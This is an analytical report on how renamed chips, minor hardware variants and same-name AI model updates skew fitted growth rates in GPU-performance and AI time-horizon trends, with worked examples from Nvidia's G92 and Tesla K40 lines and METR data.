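# Renamed products and minor variants in AI hardware and model trend lines

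## How a product name becomes a point on a trend line

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often list the chips or AI models that companies have released, with a release date and a performance measure for each, then fit a trend line and extend it into the future. Such a list is a release series. Companies choose the product names for commercial reasons. One graphics chip can go on sale under several names within two years, and a changed model can keep the name of the model it replaced. An analyst who treats each name as one product will sometimes count the same product twice and sometimes miss a real change.

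Two well-known rates come from series like these. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision grew by 36% a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, tracks the length of the software tasks that models complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and of 131 days for models released since 2023.

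### From a release to a growth rate

The analyst has to decide what counts as one product. Epoch AI, a research group, names variations on similar chips separately in its dataset of more than 180 AI chips, so Nvidia's H100 SXM5 80GB and H100 PCIe, two boards with the same chip design, each get a row. For AI models, the unit may be the product name or the snapshot, a fixed version of a model that usually carries a date. Epoch AI stores some results under labels such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium", which combine the name, the snapshot's date and the reasoning effort used. One file of results can therefore yield three different series, depending on whether the analyst counts names, dates or effort settings.

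Each unit then needs a date. Epoch AI dates a chip from the day someone could first buy it, rent it or use it for machine learning, and ignores pre-orders. The rule is sensible, but a renamed chip meets it again on the day of its relaunch, so old hardware can enter the series with a new date.

Each unit also needs a score, and many products never get one. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. Epoch AI leaves models with too few test results off its capability scale. Which variants become points therefore depends partly on which ones someone tested.

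The analyst then fits a line to the dates and scores, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the analyst fits the line to its logarithm, because such growth then appears as a straight line. The slope gives the growth rate, which determines the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double if it follows the fitted exponential trend. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Rahman's 36% a year gives 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.3 years.

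### What goes on the vertical axis

Chip trends mostly use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of a chip's peak speed. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. The figure depends heavily on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI's entry for one version of Nvidia's A100 lists 9.7 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers and about 310 trillion, 32 times as many, for 16-bit numbers on the chip's specialised AI circuits. A trend line that switches formats partway through will therefore show a jump caused by the switch rather than by a new chip.

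For AI models, one common measure is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of ability. It works somewhat like a chess rating. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), which is 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

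Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, and the same difference corresponds to a larger change in score on some benchmarks than on others. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the ARC-AGI benchmark and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's measure. Epoch AI refits the whole system as results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly without the model being retested.

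METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended.

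The time horizon is a weaker measure at both ends of its range. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. At the lower end, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

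### A small worked example

METR's January 2026 update compares old and new estimates for a dozen models. Six of those with new estimates beat every earlier model in the comparison, so they would all pass the "state of the art on release" filter, which keeps only products that did so when they came out.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 |
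| GPT-4, November 2023 snapshot | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 |

A least-squares line through the logarithms of these six horizons gives a doubling time of about 137 days. If the analyst counts GPT-4 as one product and keeps only its first snapshot, the doubling time becomes about 151 days. After five more doublings, a 32-fold rise, the two forecasts differ by about 70 days. Dropping the November snapshot changes the result this much because it lies well below the line through the other five models, which passes through roughly 10 minutes on that date. Including it lowers the early part of the line and makes the later rise look steeper.

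The numbers alone give little reason to include it. It beat the March snapshot by a tenth of a minute, while METR's confidence interval for it runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. On METR's older set of tasks, the same snapshot scored 8.5 minutes, which would have put it close to the trend line. Fithian's finding suggests one reason the two scores differ so much: where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small difference in measured ability becomes a large difference in minutes.

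Using only six points exaggerates the influence of each one. METR counts eleven models as state of the art in its new data, and its interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, contains both results. Still, 10% is not negligible for this trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times behind the chart to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that no human had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although counting the failed attempts raised the individual horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors that push every model in the same direction largely cancel out of a slope, but a decision about which names to count affects only some points, so its effect doesn't cancel in the same way.

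### Four ways a name can mislead

The simplest case is a relabelled product, which has a new name but no material change in what the analyst measures. Nvidia's GeForce GTS 250 graphics card of March 2009 was its earlier GeForce 9800 GTX+ under a new name. De Maesschalck (2009), in *NVIDIA G92 GPU to get rebranded at CeBIT 2009*, quoted Nvidia's notice to its partners that the card "carries over the same specs and features of 9800 GTX+".

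A new name may instead go to a minor variant, which is an existing product with a small change such as more memory, a faster clock or more computation per answer. For example, Nvidia first sold the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and later released an 80-gigabyte version with the same peak speed. Whether the change matters depends on what the chart measures. A buyer with a large model to run may need the extra memory, but a plot of FLOP/s gains only a second point at the same height.

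Developers also release same-name updates, which are changed models that keep their predecessor's name. OpenAI, for example, released several versions of GPT-4o on different days. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI groups results only if the models share both a name and a release day, so the GPT-4o versions stay separate. Within each group, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosting companies.

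Finally, a company can put its own name on a product built from another developer's work. The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* identifies the starting point as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained that model further on text and code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. The result is a different model, but it provides little independent evidence of how fast developers can build one from scratch.

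### Why sellers rename

When a seller renames an older product, it is often filling a gap in its range and need not intend to deceive anyone. Wilson (2009), in *NVIDIA GeForce GTS 250*, wrote that Nvidia had no cheaper version of its newest chip, the GT200, while its competitor AMD had released a strong mid-priced design. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce GTS 250* adds a likely reason: the GT200 was too large and expensive for cheaper cards. The older chip still performed well, so Nvidia sold it again.

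A product's name also indicates its generation. According to the hardware site Tech ARP, which harshly criticized the launch, Nvidia chose the new name to make the card seem part of the current GTX 200 family. A current-looking name can also help a company clear stock of an older part.

A renamed product can also look like rapid progress on a chart of speed per dollar. Fudzilla's *A rebrand is born* gives $229 as the price of the 512 MB 9800 GTX+ in June 2008, and $129 before tax as Nvidia's intended price for the equivalent GTS 250 nine months later. An analyst would need to know what the old card cost by then before crediting the new one with any of the improvement.

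Sellers of AI models use names and modes to separate customers by what they will pay. One example is Cursor's Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output cost $2.50 in the standard mode and $15 in a fast mode.

Governments can also prompt new names. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips but the same peak FLOP/s. The new name served a legal purpose, but it still adds a duplicate point to a chart of peak speed.

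Sellers can be open about a product's origins. Nvidia told its partners what the GTS 250 was. In a public post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor on Composer 2 and described Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5 as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". But Moonshot was responding to reports about the model's origin, and an analyst working from product names alone would have learned nothing from the post.

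### What a name can do to the fit

To tell whether a name has distorted a trend, we need to know what changed in the product, how the dataset's compilers recorded it, and how much the fitted rate changed as a result. A striking finding about the product may have little effect on the rate. A relabelled card in the middle of a long series can leave the slope almost unchanged, whereas the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, a real update, changed the fitted rate by a tenth in a six-point trend.

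Most directly, an old score with a new date changes the slope of the trend line. It makes growth look slower if it falls late in the series and can make it look faster if it falls early. Repeated points also make the reported margin of error too narrow if a formula treats six names for one chip as six independent observations. When a company submits many versions and the analyst keeps the best, the frontier can rise by luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate that version's true ability.

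## One graphics chip under several names: Nvidia's G92, 2007 to 2009

The GeForce GTS 250 came near the end of a long run of cards that used Nvidia's G92 chip. Chiappetta, in *NVIDIA GeForce GTS 250 Mainstream GPU*, a review for the site HotHardware, counted at least seven GeForce desktop cards with the chip by March 2009. Over sixteen months Nvidia raised the chip's clock speed, enabled processors it had disabled in the first card, moved production to a finer manufacturing process and cut the price. The cards' names did not show which of these changes came with which card.

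### Five cards, one design

A GeForce card does its arithmetic on many small units, which Nvidia calls stream processors. The G92 has 128 of them. Nvidia left only 112 enabled in the 8800 GT, according to *NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GT*, an entry in TechPowerUp's online hardware database. Peak speeds below are in GFLOP/s, or billions of FLOP/s.

| Card | Launch | Processors | Processor clock | Process | Peak GFLOP/s | Launch price |
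|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GT | 29 October 2007 | 112 | 1.500 GHz | 65 nm | 336 | $199–$249 |
| 9800 GTX | 1 April 2008 | 128 | 1.688 GHz | 65 nm | 432 | $299 |
| 9800 GTX+ | 16 July 2008 | 128 | 1.836 GHz | 55 nm | 470 | $229 |
| 9800 GT | 21 July 2008 | 112 | 1.500 GHz | 65 nm at first | 336 | $160 |
| GTS 250 (512 MB) | 3 March 2009 | 128 | 1.836 GHz | 55 nm | 470 | $129 |

Most of these figures come from launch coverage: AnandTech for the 8800 GT, *Nvidia GeForce 9800 GTX 512MB* (Smalley, 2008) for the 9800 GTX, *NVIDIA's First 55nm GPU* (Lal Shimpi and Wilson, 2008) for the 9800 GTX+, and *Nvidia officially launches GeForce GTS 250* (Hardwidge, 2009) for the GTS 250. The date and price of the 9800 GT come from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce 9800 GT*.

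Even a launch price can be vague, as it was for the GeForce 8800 GT. Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA Answers Gamers' Demands With GeForce 8800 GT* (2007), gave a price range of up to $259, and *NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GT* (Wilson, 2007) reported Nvidia's warning that no $200 cards would be available at first.

Peak speed is the number of processors times the operations each does per clock cycle times the clock speed. Each processor can do two operations per cycle, one multiplication and one addition, so the last card in the table reaches 128 × 2 × 1.836 GHz, or about 470 GFLOP/s. The 9800 GTX+ has the same three numbers and therefore the same peak. HEXUS's *GeForce what?* also lists a second figure for the 9800 GTX+, 705 GFLOP/s, which counts three operations per cycle. A dataset that used 470 for one name and 705 for the other would show a 50% gain between two identical chips.

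### Two renames, a faster clock and a new process

The 9800 GT was a relabelled 8800 GT. HEXUS's *Table of Doom, and specification musings* lists the same processor count, clocks and memory for both, though the 9800 GT added HybridPower, which lets some computers switch the card off during light use. The new name could also come to cover several slightly different cards. HEXUS expected later 9800 GTs to use 55 nm chips, and Hardware Canucks found that some board makers were fitting "unlocked" chips while others used the standard ones.

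The 9800 GTX was a minor variant of the 8800 GTS 512, which Nvidia released in December 2007. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce 9800 GTX Review* listed 416 GFLOP/s for the older card and 432 for the newer, a gain of just under 4%, along with 13% more memory bandwidth. Nvidia still numbered the 9800 GTX as a new generation, going from 8 to 9. HEXUS's *Another 9-series card. What's new this time, huh?* argued that 8900 GTX would have been a fairer name.

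Three months later Nvidia moved the chip to a 55 nm process and added only a plus sign to the product's name. AnandTech pointed out that this was the smallest name change in the sequence, even though it came with the biggest design change. The chip still had 754 million transistors, but it shrank from 330 square millimetres to roughly 230, by HEXUS's estimate, so the manufacturer could fit more chips on each silicon wafer.

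The new process barely affects a chart of speed, though. The 9800 GTX+ ran about 9% faster than the 9800 GTX, but buyers could already get that speed from the older process. Lal Shimpi and Wilson tested a 65 nm 9800 GTX that EVGA had set to the same processor clock as the GTX+. The 55 nm card drew only about 3% less power. Nvidia mainly gained a cheaper chip, which mattered later, when it cut the price.

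btarunr's *NVIDIA to Roll Out ''New'' GeForce GTS 250 at CeBIT* reproduced Nvidia's notice to its partners about the card. In it, Nvidia said the GTS 250 had the same chip, memory, circuit board and cooling as the 9800 GTX+, and that "the only change is a new VBIOS to implement the new branding". The VBIOS, or video BIOS, is a small program stored on the card that starts it up and identifies it to the computer.

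That description fits the 512 MB card better than the 1 GB version. Hardwidge reported that the new board was 9 inches long instead of 10.5 and had one power connector instead of two. AnandTech found that only the 1 GB card was certain to have this board, which lowered its power use, and Wilson noted that, oddly, the card with more memory drew less power. This difference might justify giving the 1 GB card its own point on a chart of energy efficiency, but not on a chart of FLOP/s, since neither version computes any faster.

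Ujesh Desai, then Nvidia's general manager for GeForce, told Hardwidge that customers, board makers and retailers had found two parallel naming schemes confusing and had asked the company to simplify them. Yet within weeks Nvidia had introduced another name, the GTS 150, for a card it sold only to computer makers (Hardwidge, *Nvidia quietly launches GeForce 100-series GPUs*, 2009). The card had 128 processors at 1.836 GHz, so its peak was also 470 GFLOP/s.

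An analyst can't rely on matching specifications to catch these duplicates. TechPowerUp's entry for the GTS 250 lists a processor clock of 1.512 GHz, a peak of 387 GFLOP/s and a launch price of $199, all of which differ from the launch reviews. TechPowerUp also dates the 9800 GTX+ to 16 January 2009, six months after Lal Shimpi and Wilson expected it in shops. The two entries therefore make the GTS 250 look like a slower successor released seven weeks after the 9800 GTX+, whereas the reviews describe the same card released under a new name nearly eight months later.

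### What the rename does to a speed trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the speed of graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 doubled every 2.31 years. At that rate, speed should grow by a factor of 2^(0.667/2.31), or about 1.22, in eight months. The GTS 250, which was the 9800 GTX+ renamed eight months later, was no faster. If the 9800 GTX+ lay on the trend line, the GTS 250 lies 18% below it.

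How far one such point tilts the line depends on its date and on how many other points there are. For a least-squares line, adding a point changes the slope by

[n/(n+1)] (x_d − x_mean) e / ( S_xx + [n/(n+1)] (x_d − x_mean)² )

Here n is the number of points already in the series, x_d is the date of the added point, and x_mean is the average date of the original points. S_xx is the sum of the squared distances of the original dates from x_mean, so it measures how widely they are spread. The residual e is the new point's height above the old line at date x_d, and is negative if the point lies below the line. The factor n/(n+1) appears because the new point also shifts the average date slightly towards its own. Heights are logarithms of speed, as for any exponential trend.

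The denominator is always positive, so whether the slope rises or falls depends only on (x_d − x_mean) and e. For a point below the line, e is negative. If the point falls late in the series, x_d − x_mean is positive, so the product is negative and the slope drops. If it falls early, both terms are negative and the slope rises. If it falls on the average date, the whole line moves down and its slope stays the same.

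Suppose that eleven chips come out six months apart over five years, all exactly on a trend that doubles every 2.31 years. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is 0.433 doublings a year, and S_xx, the sum of squared deviations of the launch dates from their average, is 27.5. The seller then relaunches the chip from the end of year four, unchanged, under a new name eight months after its debut. Counted as a twelfth chip, the relaunch is 0.289 doublings below the trend and 2.17 years after the average date, so it lowers the slope by 0.018 and lengthens the doubling time from 2.31 to 2.41 years. If the seller instead relaunches the first chip, also unchanged and after eight months, the slope rises by 0.016 and the doubling time shortens to 2.23 years.

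A late relaunch changes the trend less when there is more data. With ten chips on each of those eleven dates, it moves the doubling time only from 2.31 to 2.32 years. A short series is more sensitive, and the G92 cards are an extreme case. A line through the 8800 GT, 9800 GTX and 9800 GTX+ has a doubling time of 1.4 years, and adding the GTS 250 raises it to 2.9 years.

The 1.4-year figure is also suspect, because all three cards use the same chip design. Peak speed rose by a factor of 1.40 from the 8800 GT to the 9800 GTX+. A higher clock speed contributed a factor of 1.22, and the remaining factor of 1.14 came from switching on processors that were already on the chip. Removing the GTS 250 would eliminate the obvious duplicate, but the growth rate would still depend heavily on which parts of the chip Nvidia chose to switch on.

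### A price cut recorded as a new product

On a chart of speed per dollar, the same rename can make the trend line steeper instead of flatter. The 9800 GTX+ offered 2.05 GFLOP/s per dollar at its launch price of $229, and the 512 MB GTS 250 offered 3.64 at $129. That is a 78% improvement in under eight months, a rate that would double speed per dollar in about nine months. A late point that far above the line makes progress look faster, and an analyst who removed the GTS 250 from the speed chart may want to remove it here too.

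The price of 470 GFLOP/s did fall, though, by $100 between July 2008 and March 2009. A list of launch prices gives each name only one price, so it doesn't show a price cut unless the seller also renames the product. The prices that reviewers reported in between show how much such a list leaves out.

| Date | Card | Price | GFLOP/s per dollar | In a list of launch prices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 9800 GTX | $299 | 1.44 | Yes |
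| June 2008 | 9800 GTX | $199 | 2.17 | No |
| July 2008 | 9800 GTX+ | $229 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Just before the rename | 9800 GTX+ (512 MB) | about $149 | 3.15 | No |
| March 2009 | GTS 250 (512 MB) | $129 | 3.64 | Yes |

Lal Shimpi and Wilson (2008) reported in *ATI Radeon HD 4850 Preview* that Nvidia had cut the 9800 GTX to $199 when it announced the 9800 GTX+. At those prices, the new card was slightly worse value than the old one. Launch prices alone suggest that the 9800 GTX+ improved speed per dollar by 42%, but that improvement came from the price cut on the 9800 GTX. The cut does not appear on a trend line of launch prices because the older card kept its name and so did not get a new data point.

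The GTS 250 has the opposite problem, because most of the price drop shown at its launch had already happened. *NVIDIA (eVGA) GeForce GTS 250 1GB* (Sandhu, 2009) put the going price of the 9800 GTX+ at around $149 just before the rename, and Tom's Hardware found one for $144 two days before the launch. So about $80 of the $100 reduction came under the old name. Keeping the GTS 250 gives the chart the right price in March 2009 but makes a gradual decline look like a single drop. Deleting it leaves the chip at 2.05 GFLOP/s per dollar, 44% below what buyers could get by then.

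The 1 GB cards had a larger price cut at the relaunch itself. According to HEXUS's *GeForce GTS 250 1GB*, shops had been charging about $190 for a 9800 GTX+ with 1 GB, and Nvidia priced the equivalent GTS 250 at $149.

Part of this price cut probably counts as technical progress. The smaller 55 nm chip cost less to make, and AnandTech reported that by 2009 the factory was getting more working chips from each wafer, which lowered costs further. Competition also played a part. Lal Shimpi and Wilson thought that Nvidia would never have had to cut the 9800 GTX's price if AMD had not launched the Radeon HD 4850 at $199. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD announced another round of cuts on the eve of the GTS 250's launch. Buyers of computing power benefit equally from cheaper production and thinner profit margins. But margins can only shrink so far, so a forecaster who extends the trend line for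 ten years should not expect that part of the gain to continue.

Speed-per-dollar data should include the GTS 250 as a later price for the 9800 GTX+, after the $229 of July 2008 and the $149 that followed. A chart of speed alone needs only one point for both names, dated July 2008.

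## One chip or six: how GPU datasets count variants

Anyone compiling a list of several hundred graphics processing units (GPUs) needs a general rule for counting renamed products and minor variants, and compilers have chosen different ones. For example, they differ on Nvidia's Tesla K40, a card for scientific computing from late 2013. In its 2022 study of GPU price-performance, Epoch AI dropped extra versions of a product if their specifications matched, and gave the K40c and K40d as an example of two names for one model. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, lists six K40s.

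### Six names for the Tesla K40

The letter after "K40" has little to do with speed. TechPowerUp lists the K40c with 2,880 processors, 12 GB of memory, a launch price of $7,699 and a peak of 5.05 TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP/s). It lists the same figures for the K40t, which launched six weeks later. *NVIDIA Tesla K40m Graphics Card*, *NVIDIA Tesla K40s Graphics Card* and Technical City's *NVIDIA Tesla K40d* list the same processor count, clock speeds and price.

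Technical City's *Tesla K40st* lists the card's clock as 575 MHz and its peak as 4.29 TFLOP/s, but its 2,880 processors, doing two operations per cycle, would have to run at 745 MHz to reach that peak. The K40st may be a slower card whose peak assumes a temporary boost, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Sources list different speeds even for the standard K40. Nvidia's datasheet gives 4.29 TFLOP/s, 15% less than TechPowerUp does, because TechPowerUp's peak assumes a higher clock. According to the board's specification, NVIDIA's *Tesla K40 GPU Accelerator*, Nvidia shipped every board set to 745 MHz, although it could run at up to 875 MHz, the clock TechPowerUp uses. A search for matching specifications would miss this duplicate, as it would with the G92 cards.

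### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI built its 2022 dataset from two older ones, with 223 and 413 GPUs. It removed duplicates, versions with the same specifications, and everything released before 2006, which left 470. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead counted some cards separately when they shared a name but differed in memory size or board type, so their 102 GPUs have only 82 different names. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) followed only the cheapest computing power at each date, so most variants are not on its trend line.

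| Study | Chips | Treatment of variants | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, 2006–2021 | Drops versions with the same specifications | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.46 for all, 2.95 for each month's best |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Keeps them all | 16-bit speed | 1.43 for all, 1.32 for each year's fastest |
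| AI Impacts | GPUs of all kinds, 2007–2020 | Keeps only the lowest prices | 32-bit speed per dollar | 3.8 at launch prices, 5.1 at later selling prices |

AI Impacts reports how long prices take to fall by a factor of ten. Multiplying those times by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives the doubling times in the table.

Most of the gap between 1.43 and 2.46 years exists because the two studies use different measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues also report 32-bit speed, which doubles every 1.67 years, and 32-bit speed per dollar, which grows by 31.3% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. The study with six K40s and the study that merged them therefore almost agree when compared on the same measure. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two cover different years and different kinds of chip.

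The 16-bit trend also spans two changes in hardware. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs could not do 16-bit arithmetic directly before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speed for the older chips. For chips from 2017 onward, they use the speed of Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI. Together the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. AI developers did gain that speed, but a forecaster shouldn't assume there will be another such jump.

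The kinds of chips in a dataset also affect the measured growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed grows 62% a year and 32-bit speed 51%, while Epoch AI's later hardware data give 36% and 28%. They attribute the differences to Epoch AI covering about 170 devices of many kinds and fitting separate trends to ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores. For 32-bit speed per dollar, the two datasets again give nearly the same rate, 31% and 30%.

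The extra K40s can explain very little of this. If the 102 launches were spread evenly from 2007 to 2025, the K40s would fall about two years before the average date. We can then extend the slope formula from the G92 example to five added copies. Even if the K40 were twice or half as fast as the trend predicts, the five copies would change the 32-bit doubling time by only about 0.01 years.

A check by Epoch AI is consistent with this. The speeds of 1,848 GPUs, including many without a known price, followed almost the same trend as those of the 470.

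### Repeated chips and the margin of error

Duplicates do more harm to the margin of error. The size of the effect depends on the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would provide as much information as a set of related ones.

To calculate it, take m chips whose distances from the trend line all have variance σ², with a correlation of r between any two of them. The average of those distances has variance

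σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The average of k independent distances has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives k = m/(1 + (m − 1)r). For n chips that fall into groups of m, the effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The same correction works for the slope of a trend if each group has the same number of chips and the chips within a group share a launch date, as the K40s nearly do.

For the six K40s, n and m are both 6. If the cards are identical, r is 1 and the formula gives 6/6, or one observation. The uncertain K40st might lower the correlation to 0.9, which gives 6/5.5, or about 1.1. Even a correlation of 0.5 gives only 6/3.5, or about 1.7. The six cards would count as six observations only if their deviations from the trend line were uncorrelated.

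Replacing six K40s with one leaves 97 of the 102 GPUs. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this correction widens it by just 2.5%. But the list also includes five versions of the K20, and all 102 GPUs come from 12 chip architectures, or about 8.5 per architecture. If distances from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 within an architecture, the effective sample size is 102/(1 + 7.5 × 0.5), or about 21, and the margin of error should be 2.2 times as wide.

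The figure is rough because the 0.5 is assumed and the groups are unequal. Still, it suggests that similarity within families matters more here than exact duplication. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their 90% confidence intervals from robust standard errors, which in their usual form allow for uneven scatter around the line but treat every chip as independent.

### One winner a year

Keeping only the fastest chip of each year doesn't fully avoid the problem. It limits the six K40s to at most one point for 2013, but it still selects a chip in years when Nvidia releases no new top design. In a comparison of chip makers, Del Sozzo and colleagues picked the GPU with the highest average of its 16-, 32- and 64-bit peak speeds.

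| Year | Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 16 GB | New design |
| 2018 | V100 32 GB | More memory |
| 2019 | V100S | Slightly faster clock |
| 2020 | A100 80 GB | New design |
| 2021 | A100X | An A100 on a board with a network processor |
| 2022 | H100 80 GB | New design |
| 2023 | H100 94 GB | More memory |
| 2024 | B200 | New design |
| 2025 | B300 | Revised design |

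Four of the nine winners are minor variants. To calculate growth rates, the researchers also required a published price, so they used a different 94 GB version, the H100 NVL, for 2023.

These variants can change the growth rate estimated from a short trend. The 16-bit peaks are about 125 TFLOP/s for the V100, 130 for the V100S, 312 for the A100, 989 for the H100 and 2,250 for both the B200 and the B300. A line through all nine years has a doubling time of 1.63 years with each variant included at its own peak, and 1.77 years without the four variants. The variants make growth look faster mainly because the V100 32 GB and V100S fall early in the series and well below the line.

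That seems to favour removing them, but at 16 bits the B300 is no faster than the B200, so on this measure it is also a repeat, even though its design is new. Removing it too brings the doubling time back to 1.64 years. Deleting only the products with familiar names can therefore give a result further from the fully cleaned one than deleting nothing.

The yearly rule is useful for showing what a buyer could get. Its 2018 entry correctly shows that Nvidia released no faster data-centre GPU that year, but the entry isn't evidence of another new design. The "state of the art on release" filter would remove the V100 32 GB, A100X, H100 94 GB and B300 from a 16-bit chart and keep the V100S because of its 4% gain.

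Counting only the best GPUs from each period can make progress look faster or slower. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, each year's best GPUs improved faster than the full list, probably because the list includes small, low-power cards from recent years. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, the best GPUs improved more slowly. The 57 GPUs with the best speed per dollar in their month had a doubling time of 2.95 years, compared with 2.46 for all GPUs. When the best were chosen by speed alone, their doubling time was 2.69 years, compared with 2.31 for all GPUs.

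### Launch prices, selling prices and the running minimum

AI Impacts avoided most duplicates by tracking a running minimum, the lowest price per FLOP/s that any chip had reached so far. If a seller relaunches a chip with a new name or date at the same price or a higher one, the minimum doesn't change. The five later K40s wouldn't lower it, since they cost the same as the first and are no faster.

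A cheaper duplicate lowers the minimum price per GFLOP/s only if it beats every rival on that measure. Nvidia's GTS 250 offered 3.64 GFLOP/s per dollar in March 2009, but AMD's Radeon HD 4850, at $199 and about 1,000 GFLOP/s, had already offered 5.0 the previous summer. The GTS 250 would therefore not have affected a running minimum for the whole market.

AI Impacts found that the launch price of the cheapest 32-bit computing power fell by a factor of ten every 12.5 years, based on data from late 2007 to early 2020. It also measured what it calls active prices, the prices at which shops and resellers sold the cards over time. It took these from the benchmarking site PassMark, which had 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020. Measured this way, a tenfold fall took about 17 years.

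Part of the difference comes from the periods the two series cover. When AI Impacts restricted the launch prices to 2011–2019, the figure rose from 12.5 years to 13.5. Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up selling prices in 2017, and stopping that series at the end of 2016 lowers its figure from 17 years to 16.

The rest may come partly from price cuts on older cards, which a list of launch prices leaves out. AMD's Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but cost about $185 by March 2011. At the start of that year, the best selling price per FLOP/s was about a quarter below the best launch price, so the trend line for selling prices starts lower and has less far to fall. AI Impacts preferred the 17-year figure because it better reflects what buyers paid.

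PassMark's data also contained renamed cards. One entry was listed as "Radeon HD 7970 / R9 280X", and AI Impacts matched it to the HD 7970 in TechPowerUp's database. In a few other cases, a single PassMark entry covered two cards that TechPowerUp listed separately, and AI Impacts assumed the earlier or less powerful one. None of these ambiguous cards set the minimum, so the choice probably had little effect on the trend.

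A single wrong price can set a minimum. AI Impacts' second dataset listed very cheap FirePro S7150 cards on sale in 2014, two years before AMD released them. AI Impacts used that dataset only as a check, and it discarded the cheapest 5% of PassMark's prices in each ten-day period. For the launch prices, it offered a $20 bounty to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU per FLOP/s than its 2017 minimum, and nobody claimed the bounty.

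Using a minimum also leaves few data points for fitting a trend. Epoch AI distrusted an AI Impacts estimate for one type of 16-bit arithmetic because it was based on only nine points.

### Chips made to fit export rules

Export controls have produced variants that are harder to classify. The US rule of October 2022 covered chips with both at least 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips and a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. That score is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number, using whichever number format gives the highest result. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its NVLink connection to other GPUs runs at 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it.

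A chip was exempt from the US export rule if it failed just one of the rule's conditions. Nvidia slowed the A800's link to 400 GB/s and put the chip into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. In 2023 the government tightened the rule to cover both chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less computing power.

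| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 80 GB | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 80 GB | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
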